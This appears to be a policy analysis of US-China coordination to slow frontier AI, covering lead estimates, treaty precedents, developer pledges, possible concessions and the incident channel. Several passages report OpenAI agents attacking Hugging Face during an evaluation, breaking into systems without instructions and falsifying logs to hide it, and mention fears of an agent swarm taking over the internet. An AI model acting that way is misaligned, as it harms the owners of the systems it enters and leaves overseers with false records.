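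If only American developers slow down, the time they gain for safety work before China catches up cannot exceed their lead. If they worked at half speed and Chinese developers carried on as before, a lead of six and a half months would last 13 months. If the Americans stopped completely, it would last six and a half. In both cases they would gain six and a half months for safety work. Amodei hopes that slowing down could provide "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. Unless China slowed down too, gaining one year would use up the whole lead, even at the top of his own range for its length.

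ChinaTalk argues that slowing American AI developers would also slow Chinese ones, so the United States could regulate without an agreement with China. Chinese developers save effort by following closely behind American ones. They train on the outputs of American models (distillation) and adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 or 14 months behind without this help. If American companies held new models back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have about six months' less material to learn from, and the gap might hardly change.

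That conclusion is strongest for delays in releasing models, which would keep new models from Chinese developers without slowing the American companies' research. But some of the danger comes from models that companies are still testing. The OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during an evaluation. A limit on training or on automated research would address that danger more directly, but ChinaTalk expects it to erase a chunk of the American lead, though probably not all of it.

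Others want much more time than either estimate of the lead allows. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, so international coordination is probably necessary. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts and scenarios, want the United States to pause AI research first, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. On ChinaTalk's figures, an American-only agreement might hold for several months and perhaps a year. A two-year delay would probably be too long even if Chinese developers could learn nothing more from American ones.

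All these figures are rough. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. Companies keep some models private, and rankings can change with the tests used. ChinaTalk's estimate of 13 or 14 months is also for a situation nobody has observed, in which China could not follow the United States closely.

A lag measured in months is also a poor measure of the difference in capability if the speed of progress is changing. The research group METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, WPXI reports. A Chinese company still working at the earlier speed would need about a year to make the progress Anthropic now makes in six months. If AI speeds up Chinese research by as much, that speed advantage disappears.

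### Comparison with the arms treaties

The arms treaties suggested five conditions under which restraint might be enough to win ratification without further concessions. A treaty limited to the United States and its allies does not meet one of them, that countries outside the treaty be far behind in AI, because Chinese developers trail American ones by only months.

A treaty between the United States and China does better here because it would cover the two countries that matter most, and developers elsewhere would probably need longer to catch up. It would have more difficulty meeting the condition that terms be equal or that someone compensate for the inequality. Identical limits would require the United States to give up more if they brought both countries to the same level, and would keep China second if they preserved the gap. The two governments would have to choose what to equalise,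 and the naval conference of 1927 failed over that kind of question.

Compliance is hard to verify under all three designs. Inspectors can examine a nuclear enrichment plant, but frontier models are trained in data centres with little outside visibility, as SiliconANGLE (2026) notes. Satellite photographs of a data centre don't show whether its chips are answering customers' questions or training a new model. Special chips might eventually solve this problem. Until then, Amodei's first step is to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so they can check whether a company keeps its commitments. American companies might give METR this access, but it is much harder to imagine either government letting the other's inspectors work inside its leading laboratories.

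The companies would also be giving up something valuable, whereas the United States thought biological weapons were of little value when it gave them up. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic estimates its potential market at $30 trillion. A treaty would be easier to accept if it left companies something profitable to do, such as selling their existing models, much as the naval treaty still allowed cruisers and the test ban still allowed underground explosions.

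### Developers that ask for limits

Some leaders and employees of frontier AI companies support preparing for coordinated restraint, which suggests that restraint does not simply cost developers money. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of these companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a think tank. The Decoder lists among the signatories of the statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, Amodei and four of his co-founders; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; the chief scientist of Meta's AI work, Shengjia Zhao; and senior staff at Google DeepMind.

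The employees asked only for the ability to slow down, and they disagreed about what that meant. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he did not know what form the tools should take, and Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult. A plain-text copy of the list that akrolsmir saved on 28 July (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) contains 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. Those who withheld their names may have expected their employers to disagree.

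Amodei went further in his September essay, saying that companies must improve their models more slowly. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, he argued, and the Hugging Face attack had shown a swarm of agents pursuing targets that nobody had given them. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. In the model's terms, his estimate of P(doom) had risen.

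He also argued that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A company can therefore support a common limit while still wanting to win, because it gains more from its rivals' restraint than it loses from its own. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind agreed within a day. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had dissented two days before. Nvidia would sell fewer chips if every developer trained less, and its rivals' restraint would not make up for that. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk, who runs xAI, added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

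On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and the limits could change as safeguards improved. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. OpenAI suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

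The main way for developers to avoid a compute threshold would be to build equally capable models with less computing power. A limit based on what a model can do would still apply to them. However, a model's score depends on the text that evaluators choose, and a developer has to train the model before anyone can measure it.

OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September. It cited the competitive disadvantage of that pause as a reason for common standards, which would let companies be careful without losing ground to rivals. This is good evidence that a binding rule need not hurt a frontier developer, because a company that would slow down anyway loses less if the rule slows its rivals too.

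The same companies might also want limits because they are ahead, and a rule that preserves the current order benefits the leader. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slower one. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) makes a similar observation about Anthropic's June call for a pause, published days after the company had reportedly filed for a listing at a value near $1 trillion. In the model, however, a leader confident of winning would refuse an equal agreement unless it took the danger seriously, so these companies could be motivated by both fear and self-interest.

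The companies' voluntary sacrifices are a better guide to their motives than their writing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published the same day as OpenAI's proposal, Amodei (2026) called for laws that would include limits on how fast AI systems improve themselves. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see when training starts. It adds that in October Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors as a business risk.

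Anthropic's shares closed almost 16% higher that day. Index funds had to buy them that afternoon, so the rise does not show that investors welcomed the six-week delay, but they evidently did not consider it a serious loss. Anthropic has reported giving up more by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. In October Amodei wrote that the company had probably lost much of a several-month lead.

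### Retreat and opposition

Anthropic's record also shows how competition can weaken a promise. In February 2026 it removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, regardless of what competitors did. Semafor reported that under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead. Barrett's coalition model would predict this change when rivals can free-ride. Amodei's later proposals also fit the model, since most of them would bind Anthropic's rivals as well. He still rejects a complete stop, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

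Meta was less willing to slow down. According to ETV Bharat, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in September that the industry as a whole did not need to, although Meta's AI chief scientist had signed the July statement. If Meta stayed outside a voluntary arrangement, it could gain on the companies that joined. A law would remove that advantage within the United States, which may be why OpenAI and Anthropic both asked for one.

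The companies cannot pass that law or ratify a treaty themselves. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying "whoever wins AI wins". That statement implies that he places a high value on victory, U(W). In the model, a leader with such a high U(W) should refuse an equal agreement unless he also thinks the race is very dangerous. Later that month the White House secured a voluntary accord with leading companies on internal controls and outside audits, which the administration could support without agreeing to slow down.

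josefely's *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. The poll did not ask whether they would accept slower development if China refused to join. Some legislators want to go further than the companies do. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, and Casar restated the case for a ban within hours of Amodei's second essay, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. A treaty that only slowed development could therefore lose the votes of senators who thought it too weak as well as those who thought it too costly.

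## What could be offered in exchange for AI restraint

In the model from the last section, a country far behind in AI would pay the leader to join an agreement. Most public discussion assumes the opposite, that the United States would have to offer China something. That assumption makes sense if Chinese officials rate their chances well above the model's 20%. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

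A concession is useful only if someone is willing to provide it and it wins over people whose approval the agreement needs. A concession can also defeat the agreement's purpose by strengthening the capability that the parties agreed to limit, as nuclear aid may have done under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

| Concession | Who pays | Who might be won over | Effect on the capability under limits |
|---|---|---|---|
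| Chips | The United States, through a smaller lead | Chinese AI companies; countries with few chips | Large, unless inspectors supervise the chips |
| A share of AI's economic benefits | AI companies or taxpayers in leading countries | Poorer countries | Small, if paid in money or services |
| Access to models | Developers whose rivals can copy them | Companies and researchers that use foreign models | Large, if users can train on the outputs |
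| Safety techniques | The developers that invented them | Scientists and safety officials | Usually small |
| Lower tariffs | Producers that compete with imports | Exporters | Small |
| Chipmaking tools and parts | The United States, through a smaller lead | The Chinese government and its chip industry | Large and lasting |
| A voice in governing the agreement | Whoever would otherwise decide alone | Governments that want equal status | None directly |
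| Agreed conditions for ending it | People who want long-lasting limits | Governments and legislators who fear permanent ones | None until the limits end |

### Chips under supervision

American companies design the best AI chips, and developers need thousands of them to train a frontier model, so chips are an obvious offer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes access to AI infrastructure a benefit of membership. The United States and China would lead the coalition. Countries outside it would face export controls on chips and the inputs for making them, and possibly sanctions. Barrett's theory supports this design because members can withhold the benefit from countries that stay out.

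The draft bans training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. The ban would have covered the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, whose training took about four times the permitted maximum. Countries could keep using existing models, but any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be kept in a monitored facility.

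The limit would depend heavily on monitoring, as a rough calculation shows. If each chip performs 10^15 useful calculations a second, 16 chips would take about two years to reach the limit, while 10,000 chips would take about 28 hours and could repeat the DeepSeek-R1 run in less than five days. A country that expelled the inspectors from a large facility could therefore break the limit within days. North Korea was in a similar position when the Agreed Framework collapsed, because its spent fuel was still in the country, under seal.

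Supervised chips would appeal most to countries that have few of their own. These countries matter because the MIRI researchers expect that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. China is trying to build its own chip industry, so it has less reason to want chips that foreign inspectors can watch.

### Money, models and safety techniques

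Money adds less to a country's AI capability than chips do, although a government could spend it on chips. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from technologies that transform the world. Their five arguments draw on human rights, beneficence, the luck of where people are born, the shared body of knowledge behind every invention, and injustice in the world economy.

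This moral case is hard to turn into a treaty incentive. A side payment persuades a country to join because countries that refuse don't receive it. If everyone has a claim to the benefits, the parties would have to share them with countries that refused. They could offer basic services to everyone and reserve larger benefits for members. The human rights argument allows this, since Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that it weakens once people's basic needs are met. Some of the methods they suggest, such as publishing research and releasing models, would also spread the capability that a safety agreement limits.

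Offering China access to American models is risky because it would make distillation, or training on another model's outputs, easier for Chinese developers. According to the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, China now argues that banning distillation is an unfair trading practice. Beijing might therefore ask Washington to tolerate distillation as part of a deal, which would hurt American developers more than ordinary sales of their services would.

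The US and China could make a smaller concession by leaving each other's models on the market. *How the US and China Can Step Back* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes both governments moving to restrict them. Chinese researchers use American models through foreign proxies, and Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers a choice of models. Companies in both countries would lose from a ban, so a promise not to impose one could benefit both. But that promise probably wouldn't persuade either government to slow its own developers.

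A country gives up the least by sharing safety techniques. Before the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China would work out how to warn each other of safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems, VOA (2026) reports. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had also recommended sharing AI research. A developer may even gain by giving a technique away if its rival would otherwise lose control of a model.

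Some safety techniques also improve capability. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it more useful to an army. A test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon may itself contain dangerous information. The larger problem is that safety techniques are a weak incentive for restraint, because they help China build safer models without making up for the capability it would give up.

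### Tariffs and chipmaking tools

Lower tariffs would help Chinese exporters without giving Chinese developers any chips, but the United States has already traded them for another concession. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* describes the 2025 truce, in which China guaranteed supplies of rare earths, metals used in missiles and drones, in return for lower tariffs. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* noted in November 2026 that the truce was due to expire in January. If Washington wanted AI restraint for the same tariff cuts, it would be asking China for a second concession in return for them.

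China could also respond to new tariffs by restricting rare earths again. Its retaliation against Trump's 2025 tariffs was effective enough to make him back down, according to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*. American data centres also depend on many Chinese parts. So although tariffs give the United States something to trade, carrying out a threat to raise them would hurt it too.

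Beijing has asked more clearly for relief from export controls. Tech Trenches' *Why the US Wants an AI Deal With China*, a blog post drawing on news reports, says China wanted the controls loosened and separately sought access to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Memory and chipmaking machines would help China make its own chips, which are harder for the United States to take back.

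Renting computing power to China would be safer for the United States than selling it chips or chipmaking machines, because Washington can order a cloud company to cut off a customer within days. An exported chip keeps working for years, and a machine that makes chips could supply China long after an agreement had ended. One scenario in Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* channels Chinese demand for computing power through large American cloud companies. The Chinese government would probably value renting the least of the three, because it would depend on a service that its rival could end.

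### A voice and a way out

Countries could be offered a vote on how the agreement is run, which would cost no money and would not directly advance their AI. MIRI's draft gives the United States and China the first seats on an Executive Council, which other powerful states could join later. The council would stay small so that it could change the rules quickly. An equal vote would give China some protection against rules that kept it behind the United States in AI. But the United States would have to let China help set limits on American companies, and other countries might resent rules that two governments had written.

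An agreement that ends on known terms is also easier to join. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer. None set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had succeeded. Most dealt only with how a state could leave early.

Finke assumes a limit on the computing power used in training, which the parties would raise in steps as conditions were met. A good condition should show accurately whether AI has become safe enough, be easy to verify, respect national sovereignty and have worked before. None of the options is both highly accurate and easy to verify. A fixed date is easy to verify but doesn't indicate how dangerous AI is. Progress in safety research is more informative, but experts may disagree on how much is enough.

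Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing the limit. If governments could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. The notice should stop an outsider from building one and catching up before the members can respond.

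These terms would reassure a government that feared being stuck in second place for decades. But a government that wanted to race could reject every proposed condition and every extension, and the agreement would end after five years. Finke suggests letting a chosen group of members approve the conditions instead. With only two large powers involved, this would either restore each power's veto or let other members overrule it. Finke acknowledges that companies could also spend the fifth year preparing data centres for the end of the limit.

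Finke would leave out the right to withdraw if no outsider could catch up, partly because the Washington Naval Treaty was relatively successful. But that precedent counts against leaving it out, because the treaty had an exit clause, which Japan used to end it once the minimum term was up. The case better supports a long minimum term, which a US senator would probably also prefer to a treaty with no exit.

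### Leverage or containment

People who want an agreement with China disagree most about whether American export controls help or hinder it. *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argued that international collaboration was the rational response to Chinese advances. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place. Goldstein and Salib still want cooperation, but they now think the United States needs to be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress to get a deal that binds both countries.

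The treaty-entry model gives this argument some support. Assuming a 5% risk of catastrophe, controls that reduced China's chance of winning from 50% to 30% would lower the value of racing for China from 0.71 to 0.43, so it would accept worse terms. But the controls work as leverage only if Beijing believes that Washington will lift them when China agrees.

Many American supporters of controls don't want to lift them. Amodei wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible" so that they have room to slow down. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large the lead would have to be and got no clear answer. If no lead is large enough, the United States won't slow down or trade away its controls. Congress kept its trade penalties on Russia long after emigration had become free, so Beijing has some reason to doubt a promise to end controls.

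Critics think export controls make China less willing to cooperate. *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* (Sun, 2026) argues that they deepen the shortage that drives China to develop its own AI. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, Chinese experts said that Americans who want to slow AI and those who refuse both aim to contain China. A columnist for the American conservative site Townhall met the same suspicion in Beijing. In *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, he writes that when he cited US-Soviet nuclear coordination as a precedent, the reply was "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

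Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy at the research firm Trivium, told the Trivium China Podcast that China takes AI risk seriously but rejects the idea that its own progress is the problem. alesziegler, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks a common ceiling on capability is more likely than a deal that keeps one country behind another. If that is right, Beijing might accept a limit that let it eventually catch up but refuse one that preserved the present gap.

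Controls could increase China's need for a deal but reduce its trust in one. Which effect is larger depends partly on how quickly China can replace American chips. Rhodium Group estimated how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese firms in 2030.

| American policy | Chinese chip production stays weak | Chinese chip production grows strongly |
|---|---|---|
| Trades access to computing power | 5 times | 3 times |
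| Enforces strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

If Chinese production stays weak whatever the United States does, strict controls more than triple the American advantage. If production grows strongly either way, the controls add much less. But if Sun is right that controls push China to build its own industry, the relevant comparison could be between trading access while Chinese production stays weak and imposing strict controls while it grows strongly. The United States has five times as much computing power as China in both of those cases.

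The controls also provide less leverage as China's own chips improve, so the best time to trade them is early, which is also when their American supporters will be least willing to give them up.

### Evidence from 2026

In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing said the H200 was Nvidia's second-best chip and six times better than the best one available to China. If Beijing badly needed American chips, one would expect it to buy as many as it could.

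According to Tech Trenches, citing Reuters, the US Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese firms by May 2026 to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each, but no chips had shipped. Beijing had told the firms to pause their orders and steered them to Chinese chips. In September, NDTV reported that Beijing was still avoiding H200s to develop its own industry.

This is good evidence that the Chinese government puts self-reliance ahead of a quick supply of chips, at least on the terms offered, which included a 25% US tariff and a requirement that every chip pass through the United States for testing. It is weaker evidence that Chinese companies have the same priority. GZERO Media points out that firms kept smuggling American chips, which suggests they still wanted them. A chip concession might therefore please companies such as Alibaba without persuading the officials who decide whether China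 joins an agreement.

Washington didn't ask for AI restraint in exchange for the H200 chips, so the sale doesn't show whether China would accept such a trade. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that Trump seemed to have received nothing in return. China had agreed to the trade truce six weeks earlier without an offer of advanced chips. By allowing the sale separately, the United States lost the ability to use the same offer to obtain an AI agreement.

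Chinese companies had also been renting computing time on advanced chips they could not buy. Data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and nearby countries imported large numbers of these chips and sold access to customers in China, as the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. In mid-November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved to stop this with a rule that it said would keep companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

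The rule requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts that limit at roughly 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that chips already installed abroad can need a new authorisation if a data centre starts using them for these Chinese customers.

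China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). According to the Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), the commerce ministry said the rule departed from the consensus between the two leaders and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, but also asked to settle the matter through consultation.

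China's reaction offers support to both sides of the dispute. China bought few of the chips it was allowed to buy but protested when it lost access to rented ones, so it apparently valued that access, which supports the case for leverage. It also spoke of coercion and complained that Washington had gone back on an understanding, which supports the case that controls damage trust. Contact continued even so, and Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen that week.

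The rule was poor leverage in any case, because it named nothing China could do to have it lifted. In the Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, the Chinese scholar Chen Hong blamed the rule on domestic pressure and power struggles between US departments. If Beijing shares that view, it has little reason to think that concessions on AI would change American policy.

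China's response to the Pax Silica declaration was much milder. Pax Silica is an American initiative to strengthen technology supply chains. In November the United States and nine partners, including Japan, India and Singapore, promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. VOA reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson opposed "closed, exclusive groupings" and said AI should benefit all humanity. She also said the two governments were still in touch about the leaders' meeting, and the report mentions no threat of retaliation.

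China's reactions to the declaration and the chip rule suggest that it objects less to being left out of a group than to losing access to computing power. A coalition like the one in MIRI's draft might therefore reserve benefits for members without provoking China, so long as China could join on equal terms. However, one mild statement doesn't prove that Beijing will tolerate such coalitions. The declaration had no immediate effect on Chinese companies, whereas the chip rule threatened services they were using.

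The two measures also sent Singapore mixed signals. It signed the declaration, and within about a day the United States announced that chips going there would need licences. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) had recommended giving important partners better access to chips and using chips as leverage. Partners will value an offer of better access less if joining an American coalition doesn't protect their supply.

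### Why winning Beijing can lose the Senate

The concessions that China seems to want most would strengthen its AI, which many American legislators want to prevent. Opposition comes from both parties. Matt Pottinger, who shaped China policy in Trump's first administration, signed a letter in 2025 calling the sale of H20 chips to China a strategic mistake, according to Chatham House's *Trump’s AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said of the later decision to allow sales of the more powerful H200: "We are literally handing away our advantage."

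Congress was moving towards tighter controls before the Huang scandal. The House of Representatives passed a bill on remote access in January 2026. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told a congressional committee that members of both parties had worked on a historic package of export-control bills. After the scandal Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, complained that the administration had done too little to keep advanced chips from China. Her party had won the midterm elections on 3 November and stood to take control of both chambers.

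Suppose 72 senators would approve an AI treaty that limited the United States and China equally, but Beijing will sign only if it also gets advanced chips. If six of the 72 vote against the treaty because of the chips, it gets 66 votes, one short of the 67 it needs when all 100 senators vote. The concession needed to get China's agreement would then prevent US ratification.

Chip exporters might lobby for such a package, as Japanese exporters did when trade negotiators linked farming to industry. But Nvidia's support would be uncertain, because new customers in China might not make up for the sales it would lose at home. The scandal also made it harder for a senator to be seen helping the company.

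A president can loosen export controls by regulation, without putting chips in the treaty text. That avoids a formal vote on the concession, though senators could still reject the treaty because of it. A promise made this way is also easy to break. Between April 2025 and November 2026, the United States restricted the H20, allowed its sale for a 15% payment to the government, approved the much better H200 and then closed off remote access. GZERO Media expected Congress to attach further export controls to the annual defence bill, which might leave a president with no legal power to deliver chips already promised to China in return for restraint.

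## AI agreements reached so far, and the votes a treaty would need

The United States and China have made three agreements about AI since November 2024, and no legislator had to vote on any of them. All three are political commitments, so neither country would break international law by abandoning them.

| | Nuclear statement, November 2024 | Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 |
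|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | People control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Officials hold talks and can warn each other of AI incidents | People take part in major military decisions |
| Form | Separate accounts of a summit | Separate lists of summit outcomes | Spoken account by an American official |
| Verification | None | None announced | None announced |
| In operation | Outsiders cannot tell | Talks have begun, but neither list gives a date for opening the channel | Unclear |
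| Exchanged | The same promise | The same promise, with trade terms announced alongside | The same promise |

### Human control of nuclear weapons

Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024 and agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They signed nothing and arranged no inspections. Inspectors would have needed to examine the software in another country's nuclear command posts, which no nuclear power is likely to allow.

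The agreement between Biden and Xi required nothing new of the United States, which had already promised in its 2022 review of nuclear policy to keep a person involved in every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement covered only the decision itself. If an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles and a leader with ten minutes to respond ordered a nuclear launch, neither government would have broken the agreement, because a person had made the decision.

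China had not publicly made this commitment before, so the statement may have moved it slightly further. But Chinese leaders keep tight control of their nuclear forces, and it is hard to believe they had planned to let software launch them. The agreement therefore had almost no depth for either country. It is a counterexample to the premise that a narrow agreement must leave some party worse off, but it restrained too little to be a very interesting one.

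### A channel for incidents

American and Chinese officials held talks about AI in Geneva in May 2024, but Biden left office without a second round. Trump revived the idea of talks when he visited Beijing in May 2026. The South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported that both governments worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing the technology. In September, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to hold regular talks, with the next by November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

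The channel between the United States and China could matter more than the talks. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into an American company's systems without instructions to do so. If agents did the same to a Chinese power grid, China might think the United States was attacking it. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher cited in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would convince the other that it had not ordered such an attack.

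For a warning to work, the company has to notice what its system has done and tell its own government. That government has to decide whether the incident is serious enough to report, and an official has to reach the right person on the other side. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents at home, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other.

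Triolo thinks a likely trigger for a warning is an AI agent getting into websites or other online resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Suppose American agents break into 100 Chinese websites and one of the break-ins closes a hospital. Triolo's trigger would produce 100 warnings, which officials might start to ignore, while Chan's would produce one, possibly after patients had suffered. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose.

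The government that receives a warning also has to believe it. A denial alone is weak evidence, because a government that had ordered an attack would also call it an accident. Computer logs of what the agents did would be more convincing, but they could reveal a company's secrets, and Triolo thinks the channel will last only if the two sides can protect sensitive information. An honest government could also unknowingly pass on false logs. VOA reports that the agents in the July attack tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

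Older channels between the United States and China have failed when relations were at their worst. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control talks because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. An AI channel would be most useful at such times, when either government is most tempted to stop responding.

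A government has good reason to warn honestly of an accident, even if it never receives a warning in return, because doing so may prevent retaliation. The incident channel is therefore close to self-enforcing, and neither government needed a concession to accept it. A limit on training is different, because a developer that observes it gives up an advantage its rival may keep.

### Whether the trade terms paid for the AI terms

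The September summit also produced agreements on trade. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) lists reciprocal tariff cuts worth $30 billion alongside the AI dialogue, a joint position on Iran and the arrival of two giant pandas at Zoo Atlanta. CNA's *China, US agree to AI dialogue, tariff cuts on $30 billion* (2026) called the tariff cuts the clearest breakthrough. If China had accepted the AI terms in return for lower tariffs, the summit would be an example of issue linkage.

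The best evidence that the incident channel was linked to the tariff cuts is that the same negotiators dealt with both. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026), China's commerce ministry said the first AI dialogue took place within the eighth round of trade consultations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worked on both the channel and the tariff cuts at those meetings. Negotiators who discuss two subjects in the same week can easily exchange concessions on one for concessions on the other, and they may have reasons not to admit it.

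Neither government's published list makes one item a condition of another. The Tribune's *US, China agree on favourable tariff for $30 bn non-sensitive goods* (2026) summarises the American list, in which the tariff terms cover $30 billion of goods in each direction. American farm products, timber and medical devices would face lower tariffs in China, as would Chinese toys, small appliances and children's car seats in the United States. The two countries' tariff cuts therefore roughly balance, leaving no extra concession to exchange for AI restraint.

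One trade item favoured only the United States. The White House said China would import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal a year in 2027 and 2028, but The Free Press Journal's *Trump-Xi Talks* notes that the promise was missing from China's list. If the coal was a concession for anything on AI, it came from China. It was more probably part of the trade bargain, or a promise the two governments understood differently.

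Events after the summit also suggest that the AI and trade terms were separate. The trade board met on 13 November and announced no new agreements, according to ABC Color's *China y EEUU abordan por videoconferencia rebajas arancelarias mutuas* (2026). The tariff cuts could not take effect until each country completed its domestic procedures. Three days after the meeting, the United States restricted China's access to rented chips. If China had agreed to talk about AI in exchange for trade benefits, it would have had good reason to hold back on AI until it received them. Xi still called for closer communication on AI safety that week.

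The AI and trade terms were therefore probably announced together but not traded for each other. The AI terms required so little that neither government had to offer concessions to get the other's consent, so their success doesn't show that a more demanding agreement could do without linked concessions.

### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports Xi's view that the two countries should work together against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The White House had not published its own account of the meeting when RMF24's *USA otrzymały wyraźne ostrzeżenie od Chin. Trump odpowiedział ws. Tajwanu* (2026) appeared. The more specific promise about military decisions comes from an interview Bessent gave the next day.

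Bessent described the promise in two ways, according to The Straits Times. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that nobody should launch a major military operation without human involvement. The difference matters for existing weapons, such as warship guns that can detect and shoot down an incoming missile automatically because a sailor might be too slow. Firing one without a person's approval could break the first version of the promise but not the second, since shooting down a missile is not a major operation.

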